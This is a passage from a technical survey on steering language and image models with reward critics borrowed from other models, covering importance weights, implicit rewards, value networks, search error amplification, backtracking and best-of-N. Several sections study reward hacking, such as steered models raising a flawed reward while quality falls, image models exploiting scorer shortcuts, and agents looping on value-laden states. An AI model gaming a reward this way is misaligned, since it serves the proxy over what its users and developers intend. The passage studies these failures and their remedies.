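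They also prove that the estimation works if the data come from a policy close enough to the new one. Their error bound multiplies together a mismatch factor for each step. Over 100 steps, a factor of 1.01 per step gives about 2.7, while a factor of 1.1 gives about 14,000. Varied data therefore can't replace data that resemble what the new policy would do.

Simulated control tasks showed the same problem in practice. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, trained a policy on each of six tasks and took features from that policy's final value network. They collected a million samples from the policy, then added data from random or weaker policies, which made the value estimates worse. For a simulated hopping robot, where true values averaged 321, adding two million random samples raised one method's typical error from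 2.2 to 16.9. When they added data from weaker policies, another method's error was smaller than the true gap between the trained policy and the weaker one in only 5 of 24 comparisons.

Those experiments are old and involved no language models. They tested learned critics, not importance weights, though Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues say importance weights would have worked in their setup. At least 30% of the data came from the policy under evaluation, so no weight could much exceed 3. Mixing in continuations from the reference model could similarly help with steering if that model covers what the baseline misses. In the confident-guess example, drawing half the continuations from the reference model and weighting against the mixture would reduce the number needed to match one from π_T from 94 to about 3.

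### Clipped weights in language-model training

Recent work on reweighting for language models mostly concerns a much smaller mismatch, between the program that quickly generates responses during reinforcement learning and the one that computes the updates. *Beyond Precision* (2026) explains that the two programs add numbers in different orders, so rounding gives the same model slightly different probabilities in each. Weights for single tokens are biased over a whole response, and weights for whole responses vary too much when responses are long. Developers therefore cap large weights (called clipping or truncation) or discard the samples that carry them. In the paper's experiments, these corrections sometimes only delayed the collapse of training.

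Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AIS*, studied the larger gap that arises when developers generate responses at reduced numerical precision to save time. Without correction, the reduced precision lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME25, a test of competition mathematics, by 6.63%. In training runs with another model, LLaDA-8B, the effective sample size fell from over 95% of the number of samples to below 70%. No fixed cap on the weights stayed suitable throughout training. A cap of 10 let them become very uneven, and a cap of 2 suppressed too much of the correction.

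*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) distinguishes isolated tokens with extreme ratios, which should be capped, from responses that should be rejected entirely because their many small mismatches add up. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its own form of truncation limits the variance but introduces a bias that depends on how much weight it removes.

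In value transfer, that bias pulls the estimate back toward the old reward. For each cap, the table gives the value that the self-normalised estimate for the tenant's question approaches as the number of continuations grows. The useful endings to that question have a weight of 19.8.

| Cap on the weights | Estimated value of a question | Continuations needed to match one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 13 |
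| 10 | 0.48 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.1 |

Advice is worth 0.5, so even a cap of 10 restores the baseline's wrong ranking. The cap reduces the weight of endings that the baseline rarely generates, the same endings the correction was supposed to recover.

Zhou and colleagues instead blend the corrected and uncorrected estimates. They derive the ideal weight for the corrected estimate as b²/(b² + v), where b is the bias without correction and v is the variance with it. For the question, with ten continuations and an exact normaliser, this weight is 23% and the blended estimate averages about 0.18. With a hundred continuations, the weight is 75% and the average is about 0.50, level with advice. So when there are few continuations, the blend that minimises expected error still keeps much of the baseline's bias.

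## Flaws in critics read off or trained on another model

Sampling and reweighting continuations can discard millions of tokens to produce a single response. The implicit reward and a trained value network avoid this by scoring unfinished text directly, but their scores can include the old reward.

### The implicit reward of an unfinished response

For a complete response, β log(π_B/π_ref) equals the baseline reward r_B plus a constant for the prompt. To see what the ratio means for an unfinished response p, add up probabilities. A model's probability of writing p is the total probability of all complete responses that begin with p. Under the ideal aligned model, each of these has the reference model's probability times exp(r_B/β), divided by a normaliser Z(x). Summing them and dividing by π_ref(p|x) gives

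π_B(p|x)/π_ref(p|x) = E[exp(r_B/β) | p] / Z(x),

where the average E runs over the reference model's completions of p. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β log(π_B(p|x)/π_ref(p|x)) = V_B(p) − V_B(x), with V_B(p) = β log E[exp(r_B/β) | p].

V_B(p), the soft value of p, is the old reward the baseline can expect after p, minus β times its divergence from the reference model over the rest of the sequence. The log-ratio is therefore a value estimate, but for r_B and with the training penalty included.

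That penalty can change a ranking even when the old reward is the right one. In the tenant's case at β = 0.5, the aligned model's continuations have an average reward of 0.65 after a question and 0.5 after advice, but the question's soft value is 0.41, so the log-ratio ranks advice first. At β = 0.2, the question's soft value rises to 0.68 and the ranking is correct. So an opening fares worse under the log-ratio than under sampled continuations when its good endings are rare in the reference model.

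The derivation assumes that training reaches an exact optimum, but in practice the ratio also includes accidental changes from training. A baseline tuned with DPO is a special case, because DPO fits this ratio directly to people's choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents the method as a mapping between language models and reward functions, so such a baseline has no r_B other than the implicit reward.

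### Steering a large model with a small pair

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a small tuned model and its untuned version to steer a much larger one. The ratio of a response's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the untuned one is a product of per-token ratios, so its logarithm is a sum of per-token terms. Each token's term serves as an immediate reward, and the running total serves as the value of the text so far.

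1. Keep W partial responses, all starting from the prompt.
2. Let the large model write K alternative chunks of L tokens after each one.
3. Score each of the resulting texts by the small pair's log-ratio.
4. Keep the W highest-scoring texts and repeat until they are complete, then return the best.

The pair never proposes a token. The method needs only the large model's text, so that model can have a different vocabulary or be accessible only through a commercial API.

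Zhou and colleagues first tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to write positive film reviews or good summaries. In summarisation, guidance from GPT-2 brought most of the larger models close to the results of direct fine-tuning. They then used existing pairs of 7-billion-parameter models to test instruction-following on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge model to compare responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length. Guidance raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%, although the small models' own win rates were only about 10%.

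A weak model can therefore supply a useful critic, because the ratio cancels whatever the tuned and untuned versions have in common. If both are equally bad at arithmetic, that flaw largely cancels, but everything that alignment added remains. Suppose the small pair is the charity's, so that an opening compliment scores 2.6 higher in the log-ratio than an opening without one, and the large model writes compliments 10% of the time. With W = K = 4, the first step compares 16 candidates, and at least one contains a compliment 81% of the time. If the candidates otherwise score alike, the search returns a compliment in 81% of replies, compared with 60% for the small model alone.

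Zhou and colleagues did not count habits like this. In the GPT-2 experiments, the same reward generated the preference data and scored the results, so the old and new goals coincided. In the AlpacaEval experiments, a GPT-4 model judged the results, and a GPT-4 model had also supplied the preference labels used to train Zephyr, one of the lenders. These results are good evidence that the signal transfers, but they provide little evidence about a lender with a different goal.

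### A 2026 version for image models

Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, applied the idea to flow models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and changing it in small steps. At each step the network predicts a velocity, meaning the direction and size of the change. Their method, AlignGraft, adds the small pair's difference in velocity to the large model's:

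v_new = v_large + w · (v_small,aligned − v_small,base),

where w sets the strength. They prove that, at any one noise level, this is exactly the change that multiplying the large model's probabilities by the small pair's ratio to the power w would produce. No search is necessary.

Despite the proof, the borrowed value can still be wrong for the large model. Xie and colleagues show that the pair's ratio at each step is the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the small base model could finish the image. The large model might finish a half-formed image quite differently. They consider the substitution valid where the models produce overlapping kinds of image, and unreliable elsewhere.

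Borrowing worked well at moderate strength. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects in the right places, a large Stable Diffusion model's score rose from 0.68 to 0.90, close to the small aligned model's 0.93. Its position score rose from 0.28 to 0.91.

At high strength, the flaws of the old reward became visible. A pair trained on PickScore, a model of people's taste in images, produced gaudy, over-saturated colours. The pair trained on GenEval flattened scenes onto a plain white background. Xie and colleagues attribute each effect to a shortcut that the corresponding scorer over-rewards. This is unusually direct evidence of inheritance, because the large model had never trained on either reward and the defects depended on which pair was used. However, it rests on inspecting sample images. The paper is also unclear about what happens to the scores. Its appendix describes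 a reward that keeps rising while quality falls, but its main results show most scores peaking and then falling too. Where the score itself falls, reward hacking can't be the whole explanation, and the pair may be evaluating images unlike any it was trained on.

### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

A critic borrowed from one model has to score text that another model wrote. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares implicit reward models with explicit ones, which have the extra output layer described earlier, after training both on the same preference data. On held-out data from the same source, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was ahead in over 90%, and the implicit model lost 3 percentage points of accuracy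 on average and 7 at most. The implicit model also did worse when the prompts stayed the same but a different language model wrote the responses, as happens when a critic is borrowed.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an implicit model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, so its flaws can't be explained by the fact that writing a good response is often harder than recognising one. The researchers trained models to tell whether a list of points traces a closed route that visits every point in a network once. The implicit model judged 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, yet never produced a valid route. To judge correctly, it only has to make correct responses more probable relative to the reference model, and an increase from one in a trillion to one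 in a billion is enough.

Their own explanation is about how training on one response affects the scores of others. An explicit model computes its score from a hidden representation, a list of numbers that summarises the whole text. Two sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one also raises the score of the other. An implicit model's score depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others that would fit in the same place, including its synonyms.

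Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version for one-token responses, with the hidden representations held fixed. Suppose training compares "yes" with "no". The difference between the implicit model's scores for them depends only on those two tokens' parameters, because everything else cancels. Training doesn't change the parameters for "sure" and "never", so the implicit model's accuracy on that pair stays at 50% however long training runs. An explicit model can get the pair right if the representations of "sure" and "yes" are similar enough.

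In a controlled test, they trained both kinds of model to prefer four hand-written expressions of agreement over four of disagreement. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit model stayed perfect and the implicit one scored about 2%, preferring the wrong paraphrase almost every time. Eight fixed phrases are a very narrow training set, and ordinary preference data would not produce such a complete reversal. But they also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the test responses, and the implicit kind again did worse than the explicit kind.

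On mathematics and code, by contrast, implicit models trained on chat did at least as well as explicit ones. This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues, who found that implicit models did worse on nearly all outside data. The results may differ because their outside datasets were mostly chat and summaries, with familiar content in new wording.

The risk for the charity is that the lender may score a good question poorly because of its phrasing. If the lender learned to favour "Which country do you live in?", its log-ratio may be low for "Where is the flat?", even though the second question serves the tenant just as well. The lender would then give bad guidance to a larger model that words its questions differently, despite having learned to request the right information.

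### Length bias in the next model

An implicit reward is a sum of one term per token, so small errors accumulate with length. If each token of padding adds 0.01 to the reward, 200 tokens add 2, which might outweigh the penalty for a factual mistake.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) dealt with this problem in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They had a DPO-tuned model write several responses to each prompt, ranked them with the model's own implicit reward, and trained the model again on the best and worst. The implicit reward favoured long responses, so uncorrected rankings would teach the next model to write at greater length. Their correction subtracts a fixed amount c for every token:

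corrected score = β log(π_B(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − c · (number of tokens in y).

They chose c so that the preferred and rejected responses had about the same average length. This removes the average length bias without new human judgements. But it treats padding the same as a legal explanation that needs the length, and it doesn't remove the preference for compliments, because someone has to identify a bias before subtracting it.

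Lin and colleagues ran a similar loop and compared critics. After two rounds, a model trained with an explicit reward won 13.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, and one trained with the implicit reward won 11.1%. Both had started at 10.1%. The measure corrects for length, so longer answers alone do not explain the difference. The implicit reward's poorer generalisation thus affected the next model, at least by making its improvement smaller.

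### Treating a value as a reward

Value estimates are safe to use for comparing options at the same point in a text. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that using them as rewards at every step can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

Their example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the intermediate state gives −1, and the goal gives a large reward M. An agent trying to leave the common state reaches the intermediate state with a small probability ε at each step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, after which it returns to the common state. The best policy always moves, and earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.19.

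The intermediate state has a high value because the goal comes next. Suppose a flawed reward gives 1 there instead of −1. Under this reward, always moving averages 0.21 per step, because the agent spends most of its time trying to leave the common state, while staying in the intermediate state averages 1. An agent that maximises the flawed reward therefore stays, and its true average is −1, the lowest any policy can get.

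The theorem covers any reward r̂ that mixes true reward and value, so that, up to scale and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − m) · r + m · V*,

where V* is the value under the best policy and m is greater than 0. For any fixed m, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε make every policy that is optimal for r̂ earn −1. Marklund and colleagues add that common training methods can produce such a mixture. If people compare single steps by how promising the resulting situation looks, and the method assumes they are judging immediate reward, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. They also point to an older experiment with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there, because its learned reward paid for being close to the key.

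A single response cannot return to an earlier state, so the exact loop does not arise in it, but a conversation can come closer. Suppose a clarifying question has a value of 0.9 because good advice usually follows, and the advice itself gets a reward of 1 and ends the conversation. If a system gives the value as a reward at every turn, one question followed by advice totals 1.9, while ten questions with no advice total 9. This would happen even if the borrowed value network's estimates were perfect.

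Rewarding only the change in value removes the incentive, because a second question that leaves the value at 0.9 gets no further reward. The implicit reward has this form, since each token's log-ratio is the change in soft value that the token brings, and these changes add up to the total change since the prompt. However, Marklund and colleagues note that earlier experiments with approximations to such a reward gave poor results. Length bias can cause this, because a small error in each change again rewards the model for continuing.

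### Critics that learned from finished responses

A trained value network may have an advantage over the log-ratio. It computes its score from the hidden representation, as an explicit reward model does, so by the argument of Razin and colleagues it should depend less on exact wording. They tested only complete responses, however, and the network's behavior on unfinished text depends on where its training started.

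Developers often initialise the value network in PPO as a copy of the reward model. The reward model was trained on finished responses, and that training didn't determine how it should score unfinished ones. It may give the first line of an excellent answer a low score, as if the line were a complete but very short answer. The copy may also inherit the value biases from pretraining that Christian and colleagues found in reward models.

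In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences for long-CoT models, which write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. They traced the collapse to two faults. First, the copied network scored the early parts of responses too low, which biased the updates and pushed the model toward short reasoning. Second, PPO weakens the final reward as it passes it back to earlier tokens. With a common setting, the reward's weight shrinks by 5% per token, so only about 0.6% of it is left 100 tokens before the end. The value network then learns mostly from its own later predictions and very little from the final reward.

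Their method, VC-PPO, corrects both. Before reinforcement learning, it trains the value network on responses from a fixed model, using the actual final reward as the target at every token. During reinforcement learning, it still trains the value network on the undiminished reward and uses the shrinking weights only to update the language model, where they reduce noise. With these changes, PPO trained stably on competition mathematics.

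Anyone who borrows a PPO critic should therefore check how its training began, because a short run can leave much of the original reward model in place. The resulting errors would be largest in the early tokens, where steering has the most influence on what follows. The pretraining step in VC-PPO suggests a repair, which is to score stored responses with r_T and train the critic on those scores until its predictions for unfinished text match them.

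Decoupled value policy optimisation, another method from 2025, goes further by separating the two networks entirely. It trains a value model in advance on existing responses, then freezes it while the language model learns. This saves memory and avoids having each network adjust to changes in the other, but the frozen critic's estimates still reflect the models that wrote its training data. Those estimates apply less and less to the language model as it improves. The same problem arises when a language model is trained with a critic taken from another model.

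### Small value models that worked

Despite these problems, small critics have successfully steered reasoning models and search agents. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a critic with 1.5 billion parameters for competition mathematics. They took solutions from four DeepSeek models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters), cut each at random points, and had the smallest model finish them. The critic learned to predict, from every point after the cut, whether the finished solution would be correct, wrong or too long. Its estimate of correctness is therefore the value under the 1.5-billion-parameter model, much as Transfer Q* estimates a value under its baseline. The critic needs only one pass through a network, whereas Transfer Q* needs many continuations.

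The steered model writes alternative blocks of 4,096 tokens, and the search keeps those with the highest values. A weighted vote over the finished solutions then decides the answer, with the critic setting each solution's weight. The table compares this method's average accuracy on four competitions with that of majority voting, which generates the same number of solutions without a critic.

| Critic | Steered model | Majority vote | With critic |
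|---|---|---|---|
| New value model | 1.5 billion | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| New value model | 7 billion | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| New value model | 14 billion | 59.6% | 61.0% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 39.7% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math critic, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 39.7% | 40.2% |

The 6-point gain in the first row combines two effects. Using the critic only to weight the final vote already gives 43.2%, and steering adds the last 2.5 points. Steering does help, since accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues chose the blocks at random and changed nothing else.

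The last two rows show critics that other developers had trained on other solutions. These critics barely helped, although they are more than four times as large as the new critic and were also trained to promote correct mathematics. Wang and colleagues suspect that the long reasoning of the DeepSeek models was unlike anything in these critics' training data, so familiarity with the text seems to have mattered more here than size.

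The gain also shrank for the 14-billion-parameter model, and on one of the four competitions, AIME 2025, guidance lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 59.6%. That is only about two problems out of thirty, and the three model sizes had different sampling budgets, so the trend is only suggestive. Wang and colleagues again attribute it to unfamiliar text, but the critic's training data included partial solutions by larger models. Another possible explanation is that the critic learned to predict whether the *small* model would finish correctly. Suppose one approach to a problem succeeds 10% of the time for the small model and 80% for the large one, while another succeeds 40% of the time for the small model and 50% for the large one. The critic would favor the second approach, lowering the large model's success rate by 30 percentage points. Labelling the same partial solutions with the 14-billion-parameter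 model's completions would distinguish between the two explanations.

The training data may also have a gap. Wang and colleagues removed every problem on which all 56 of the small model's completions failed, about a tenth of the total. Some of those problems were faulty and others were just too hard. The critic therefore never learned what progress looks like on problems too hard for the small model, where a stronger model would benefit most from guidance.

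*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) describes an agent that answers difficult questions by searching large document collections. For a version specialised in one such test, BrowseComp-Plus, the developers trained a 4-billion-parameter value model on the agent's own searches, with the correctness of the final answer as the reward, and used this critic to steer the agent. At each step the agent proposed two continuations and took the one with the higher value. Accuracy rose from 59.6% for a single search without voting to 70.4% for 17 parallel searches with a weighted vote, so the critic accounts for only part of the gain. Voting weighted by the critic did beat plain voting over the same searches, which indicates that its scores carried useful information.

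In the successful cases, unlike the failures, the critic was trained on the reward that mattered in the end and on text similar to what the steered model would write. KARL meets both conditions. The mathematics critic meets both when it steers the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its training text resembles the steered model's writing less as that model grows. The two older critics fall short mainly on the second condition. Mudgal and colleagues' prefix scorers also fit the pattern, since they transferred successfully between models of one family with the reward unchanged.

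All of these cases meet the first condition, so they don't show how a value network behaves when r_B and r_T conflict. A correct answer is also an easier target than most because a program can check it and a flattering tone doesn't change the result, but the housing charity has no such check.

The charity could still repair much of a borrowed critic at moderate cost. Rescoring the lender's stored responses with r_T and retraining the critic on them would replace the old reward, but the critic would still predict how the lender finishes a response. Training on new responses from the model the charity wants to steer would fix that too. Even then, the critic would predict how this model finishes a response without steering, as KARL's does, and the charity would need new responses whenever it changed the model.

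## How search enlarges errors in value estimates

Even a critic trained on the right reward and on familiar text makes errors, though most may be small. Steering can turn these into large errors because it compares several estimates at each step and repeats the comparison hundreds of times in one response.

### Picking the highest estimate

Suppose ten candidate tokens are equally good and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the token with the highest estimate looks about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. The overestimate grows to about 2.5 standard deviations with 100 candidates and 3.2 with 1,000.

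The inflated estimate does no harm if the candidates really are equally good, since any choice would do as well. But if one candidate is worth 0.65, the other nine are worth 0.5, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the critic ranks the best candidate first only about half the time.

Errors do more damage when they are larger for some candidates than for others. Suppose nine candidates are worth 0.5 and are estimated exactly, while a tenth is worth 0.3 and its estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The tenth is selected 25% of the time, even though it is the worst option. Critics tend to be least accurate on text unlike their training data, so picking the highest estimate shifts the response toward such text.

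### Small losses at every token

If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the chosen candidate can be worth up to 2ε less than the best one, because the critic's estimate may be ε too high for the chosen candidate and ε too low for the best. Over T choices, these losses can add up to 2εT. With T = 200 and ε = 0.01, this gives the limit of 4 mentioned earlier. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the loss can never exceed 1, so for T = 200 the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.0025.

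Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a version for tasks with a discount factor γ:

loss ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ),

where ε is the largest error in the estimated value of any state. At γ = 0.995, which corresponds to looking about 200 steps ahead, an ε of 0.01 gives 3.98. For errors in the values of actions, which steering uses, the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* derive 2ε/(1 − γ), or exactly 4. Singh and Yee offered their result as reassurance that small errors can't make performance arbitrarily bad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise calls the bound "pessimistic but finite". It is no longer finite at γ = 1, the usual setting for text, where only the length of the response limits the loss.

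The real loss comes closer to the bound when the errors point the same way each time. Suppose a response contains 50 choices between a useful token and a padding token that lowers the achievable reward by 0.02. A critic that always overrates padding by slightly more than 0.01, and underrates the useful token by as much, picks padding all 50 times and loses the whole reward of 1. If the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the critic picks padding about 8% of the time and loses about 0.08 on average. A bias toward padding inherited from the baseline would behave like the consistent error.

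### Why stepwise sampling amplifies errors

Sampling from the steered probabilities instead of always taking the top candidate doesn't avoid the problem. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that multiply the reference model's probability for each token by a critic's score for the text up to and including that token. The paper calls this critic a process verifier. The ideal score V is the average of exp(r/α) over the reference model's completions of that text. If the critic's scores equal V, these methods sample from the ideal steered model.

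With estimated scores V̂, the probability of a complete response is the product, over its tokens, of

π_ref(token | text so far) × V̂(text with the token) / N(text so far),

where N is the average score of all possible next texts, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. If the scores are exact, N equals the score of the text so far. Each intermediate score then appears once on top and once underneath, and they all cancel, leaving only the final reward. Errors generally break this cancellation, so each step can leave behind a factor that shouldn't be there.

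In their example, the reference model writes *a*, *b* and *c* equally often, and an acceptable response contains no *c*. The ideal steered model therefore writes *a* half the time. Suppose the critic overrates by 10% every acceptable text that ends in *a*. Stepwise sampling then writes *a* 52.4% of the time. In a 10-letter response, the expected number of *a*'s rises from 5 to 5.2, which is hard to notice against a standard deviation of 1.6. In a 1,000-letter response, it rises from 500 to 524, against a standard deviation of 16. The shift grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length.

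A delay in the critic's scores can be worse. If the score of each text ignores its last token, all candidates for that token get the same score, so the method doesn't steer at all. This happens even though the score would reflect the token once the next one is added.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that this amplification does not occur when the critic is exactly right for some other reward. In the ideal case, one borrowed critic, the baseline's probability ratio π_B/π_ref, meets this condition because multiplying the reference model's probabilities by it reproduces the baseline. The old reward's flaws still affect the text, but stepwise sampling adds no further error. The ratio generally stops meeting the condition if it steers a different model or is raised to a different power. Transfer Q*'s values don't meet the condition even when exact, because they average the rewards before taking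 the exponential, not after.

### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a remedy, VGB, that can delete tokens as well as add them. It starts from an empty response and repeats these steps.

1. With probability one half, leave the text as it is.
2. Otherwise, give each possible next token a weight equal to its reference probability times the critic's score for the extended text.
3. Give deletion of the last token a weight equal to the critic's score for the current text.
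4. Choose one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight.

If the current text scores 0.6 and its extensions also average 0.6, a move deletes a token half the time. If the current text scores 0.9 but its extensions still average 0.6, the 0.9 was probably too high, and the chance of deletion rises to 60%. The method can therefore reconsider a token using information that becomes available only one token later.

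The process visits an overrated text more often, but the text's high score also makes the process back out of it more often. In the long run these effects balance, so how often the process visits each complete response depends only on the reference model's probability and the final reward.

The main theorem assumes that the final reward is exact and that every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + e of the truth. For a response of H tokens, the complete responses follow the ideal distribution almost exactly after roughly H²(1 + e)⁴ steps. But a run may end on an unfinished response, and getting a complete one may take about H runs, which brings the total to around H³ steps. For 200 tokens this is 8 million steps, ignoring constants, though a known modification reduces the total to about H². A weaker theorem allows an inexact final reward and errors that are bounded only on average.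 It guarantees only that the method seldom makes a typical good response far less likely than it should be.

The theorem suggests that backtracking could correct a borrowed critic's mistakes, such as undervaluing clarifying questions because the baseline asks them badly, provided that r_T scores the finished responses. Nobody seems to have tested this. Errors in r_T itself and habits in the prior would remain. The correction could also be slow. For the question valued at 0.2 in the earlier example, the score is too low by a factor of only 1.1 at α = 1, but by a factor of about 600 at α = 0.1. The theorem's bound raises this factor to the fourth power, and 600 becomes more than 100 billion. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual slowdown may be much smaller, but it offers no useful guarantee for an inherited error of this size under strong steering.

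The experiments used small models and critics trained for each task. On the three-letter task, VGB stayed closer to the ideal distribution than stepwise sampling did, and its advantage grew with length. In another task, a small language model had to complete rows of brackets whose beginnings were rare in its training data. VGB used about as many calls to the language model as two blockwise methods, and no setting of either method beat it on both accuracy and variety.

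Results on ordinary text and code were less dramatic. When a half-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths from 92 to 70, with standard errors of 7 and 8, and did about as well as stepwise sampling on two other measures. VGB also produced more coherent sentences without the letter "e", as rated by GPT-4o-mini. In these experiments VGB stopped at the first complete response. The theorem doesn't cover this shortcut, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that it can bias the result.

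*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the idea to continuous data and tests it on a two-dimensional problem with a known answer. With a badly wrong critic, the distance from the target fell from 2.78 after 512 completed samples to 1.07 after 32,768, close to the 1.00 achieved with an exact critic. Here too, the critic's errors slowed the method but didn't change the target it approached. The results of competing methods that steer with the same faulty scores stayed distorted.

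Backtracking helps less if the search never returns to a branch the critic has rejected. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) finds that, in logic problems, missing a dead end only adds steps to an exhaustive search, while abandoning a good branch can lose the solution. If a good branch is abandoned with probability p at each of M branch points, the solution survives with probability (1 − p)^M, which is 36% when p is 5% and M is 20. A critic that regularly undervalues clarifying questions makes this more serious mistake, and a second search with the same critic would probably repeat it.

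### Stronger steering and reward caps

Stronger steering gives errors more influence even when the number of candidates stays the same. In their work on stretching rewards, Wang and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from steering so strong that the text drifts far from ordinary language and even the reward falls.

In one experiment, researchers found reward hacking in Qwen3-8B when they steered it with ARGS, which scores unfinished text as if it were complete. They generated responses to 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF at steering strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and had GPT-4 compare 300 of them with the unsteered model's responses. They saw no hacking at 0.5. At higher strengths, the average reward kept rising, but the share of comparisons that the steered model won or tied fell below 40%.

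Capping the reward for each token reduced the problem. Caps of 5 and 2 both lowered the average reward and raised the win-or-tie rate at high strengths, and hacking did not appear at any strength tested with the cap of 2. If token rewards run from zero to the cap, steering at a strength of 2 can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 55 with a cap of 2 and 22,000 with a cap of 5.

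A cap also discards information, since all responses above it get the same score. In a test at moderate strength on another dataset, a cap raised the average reward under ARGS from 3.26 to 3.29 but lowered it under Controlled Decoding from 3.10 to 2.96, close to the unsteered model's 2.95. A cap limits how far an inherited bias in the scores can move the text, but it doesn't correct the bias. For example, if the critic gives compliments an extra 0.3 and all the scores are below 2, a cap of 2 has no effect.

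### Controlled Decoding on Llama 3 8B Instruct

Critics can fail even when they aren't borrowed. Wang and colleagues trained a Controlled Decoding critic for Llama 3 8B Instruct on ten of the model's own responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The same reward model labelled the training data and scored the results, so the critic was trained for the right reward. Even so, the average reward dropped quickly as steering grew stronger. With a different reward model, the best setting gained only 0.06, which Wang and colleagues consider indistinguishable from noise. Doubling the training data didn't help, nor did changing the learning rate or network design.

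ARGS, which needs no trained critic, raised the same model's average reward from −0.24 to 1.87. The language model could therefore be steered, and the problem was the critic or how the method used it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critic failed to generalise from its training prompts to the test prompts, but they also call the result a fundamental limitation of Controlled Decoding in this setting. That seems too strong, because they steered token by token, which Mudgal and colleagues had already found weak for helpfulness and harmlessness, and they don't report steering by whole blocks. The same critic design also worked with Qwen3-8B.

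The case is still a useful warning against assuming that disappointing text from a borrowed critic is due to the difference between the old and new rewards. A critic trained from scratch on the new reward might have done no better. Steering with each critic and comparing the results would show whether the difference in rewards is to blame.

### Best-of-N and its remedies

Best-of-N, the simplest form of search, samples N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. It uses no intermediate estimates whose errors could build up, so it shows the effect of selection alone.

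Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022, using one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and training others to imitate it. As selection became stronger, the scores given by the imitating models kept rising, while those given by the stand-in rose at first and then fell. Hsu and colleagues found the same pattern with checkable answers. They had three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters answer mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and used four reward models to pick the highest-scoring of up to 1,024 responses. As the number of responses grew, accuracy typically improved at first, then fell while the reward still rose.

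One remedy is to choose less greedily. Instead of always taking the top response, a method can pick at random with weights that increase with the reward. Hsu and colleagues compare exponential weights, as in the steering rule, with weights that increase only linearly. Linear weights prevented hacking but stopped improving early. Their own method, Best-of-Tails, adjusts the weights for each prompt:

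weight = [1 + (a − 1)r/λ]^(1/(a − 1)),

where r is the reward, λ sets how strongly rewards count, and a lies between 1 (exponential) and 2 (linear). At λ = 0.1, a response with reward 1 is 148 times as likely to win as an equally common one with reward 0.5 if a is near 1. The factor is 2.9 at a = 1.5 and 1.8 at a = 2.

The method sets *a* according to how the best scores are spread. If many responses score close to the maximum, *a* moves toward 2, because their order may reflect errors more than quality. If high scores are rare, *a* moves toward 1, because a rare high score is more likely to be worth pursuing. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, this method reached higher accuracy than linear weights without the later decline. However, it needs many samples, and they warn that its estimate of the spread is noisy with fewer than about 50. Transfer Q* compares only ten candidates at a time, so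 it could not readily use the same rule.

Other remedies involve a similar tradeoff. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes reward hacking to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and its more pessimistic selection method keeps improving results as N grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates reward hacking but may be too conservative in practice.

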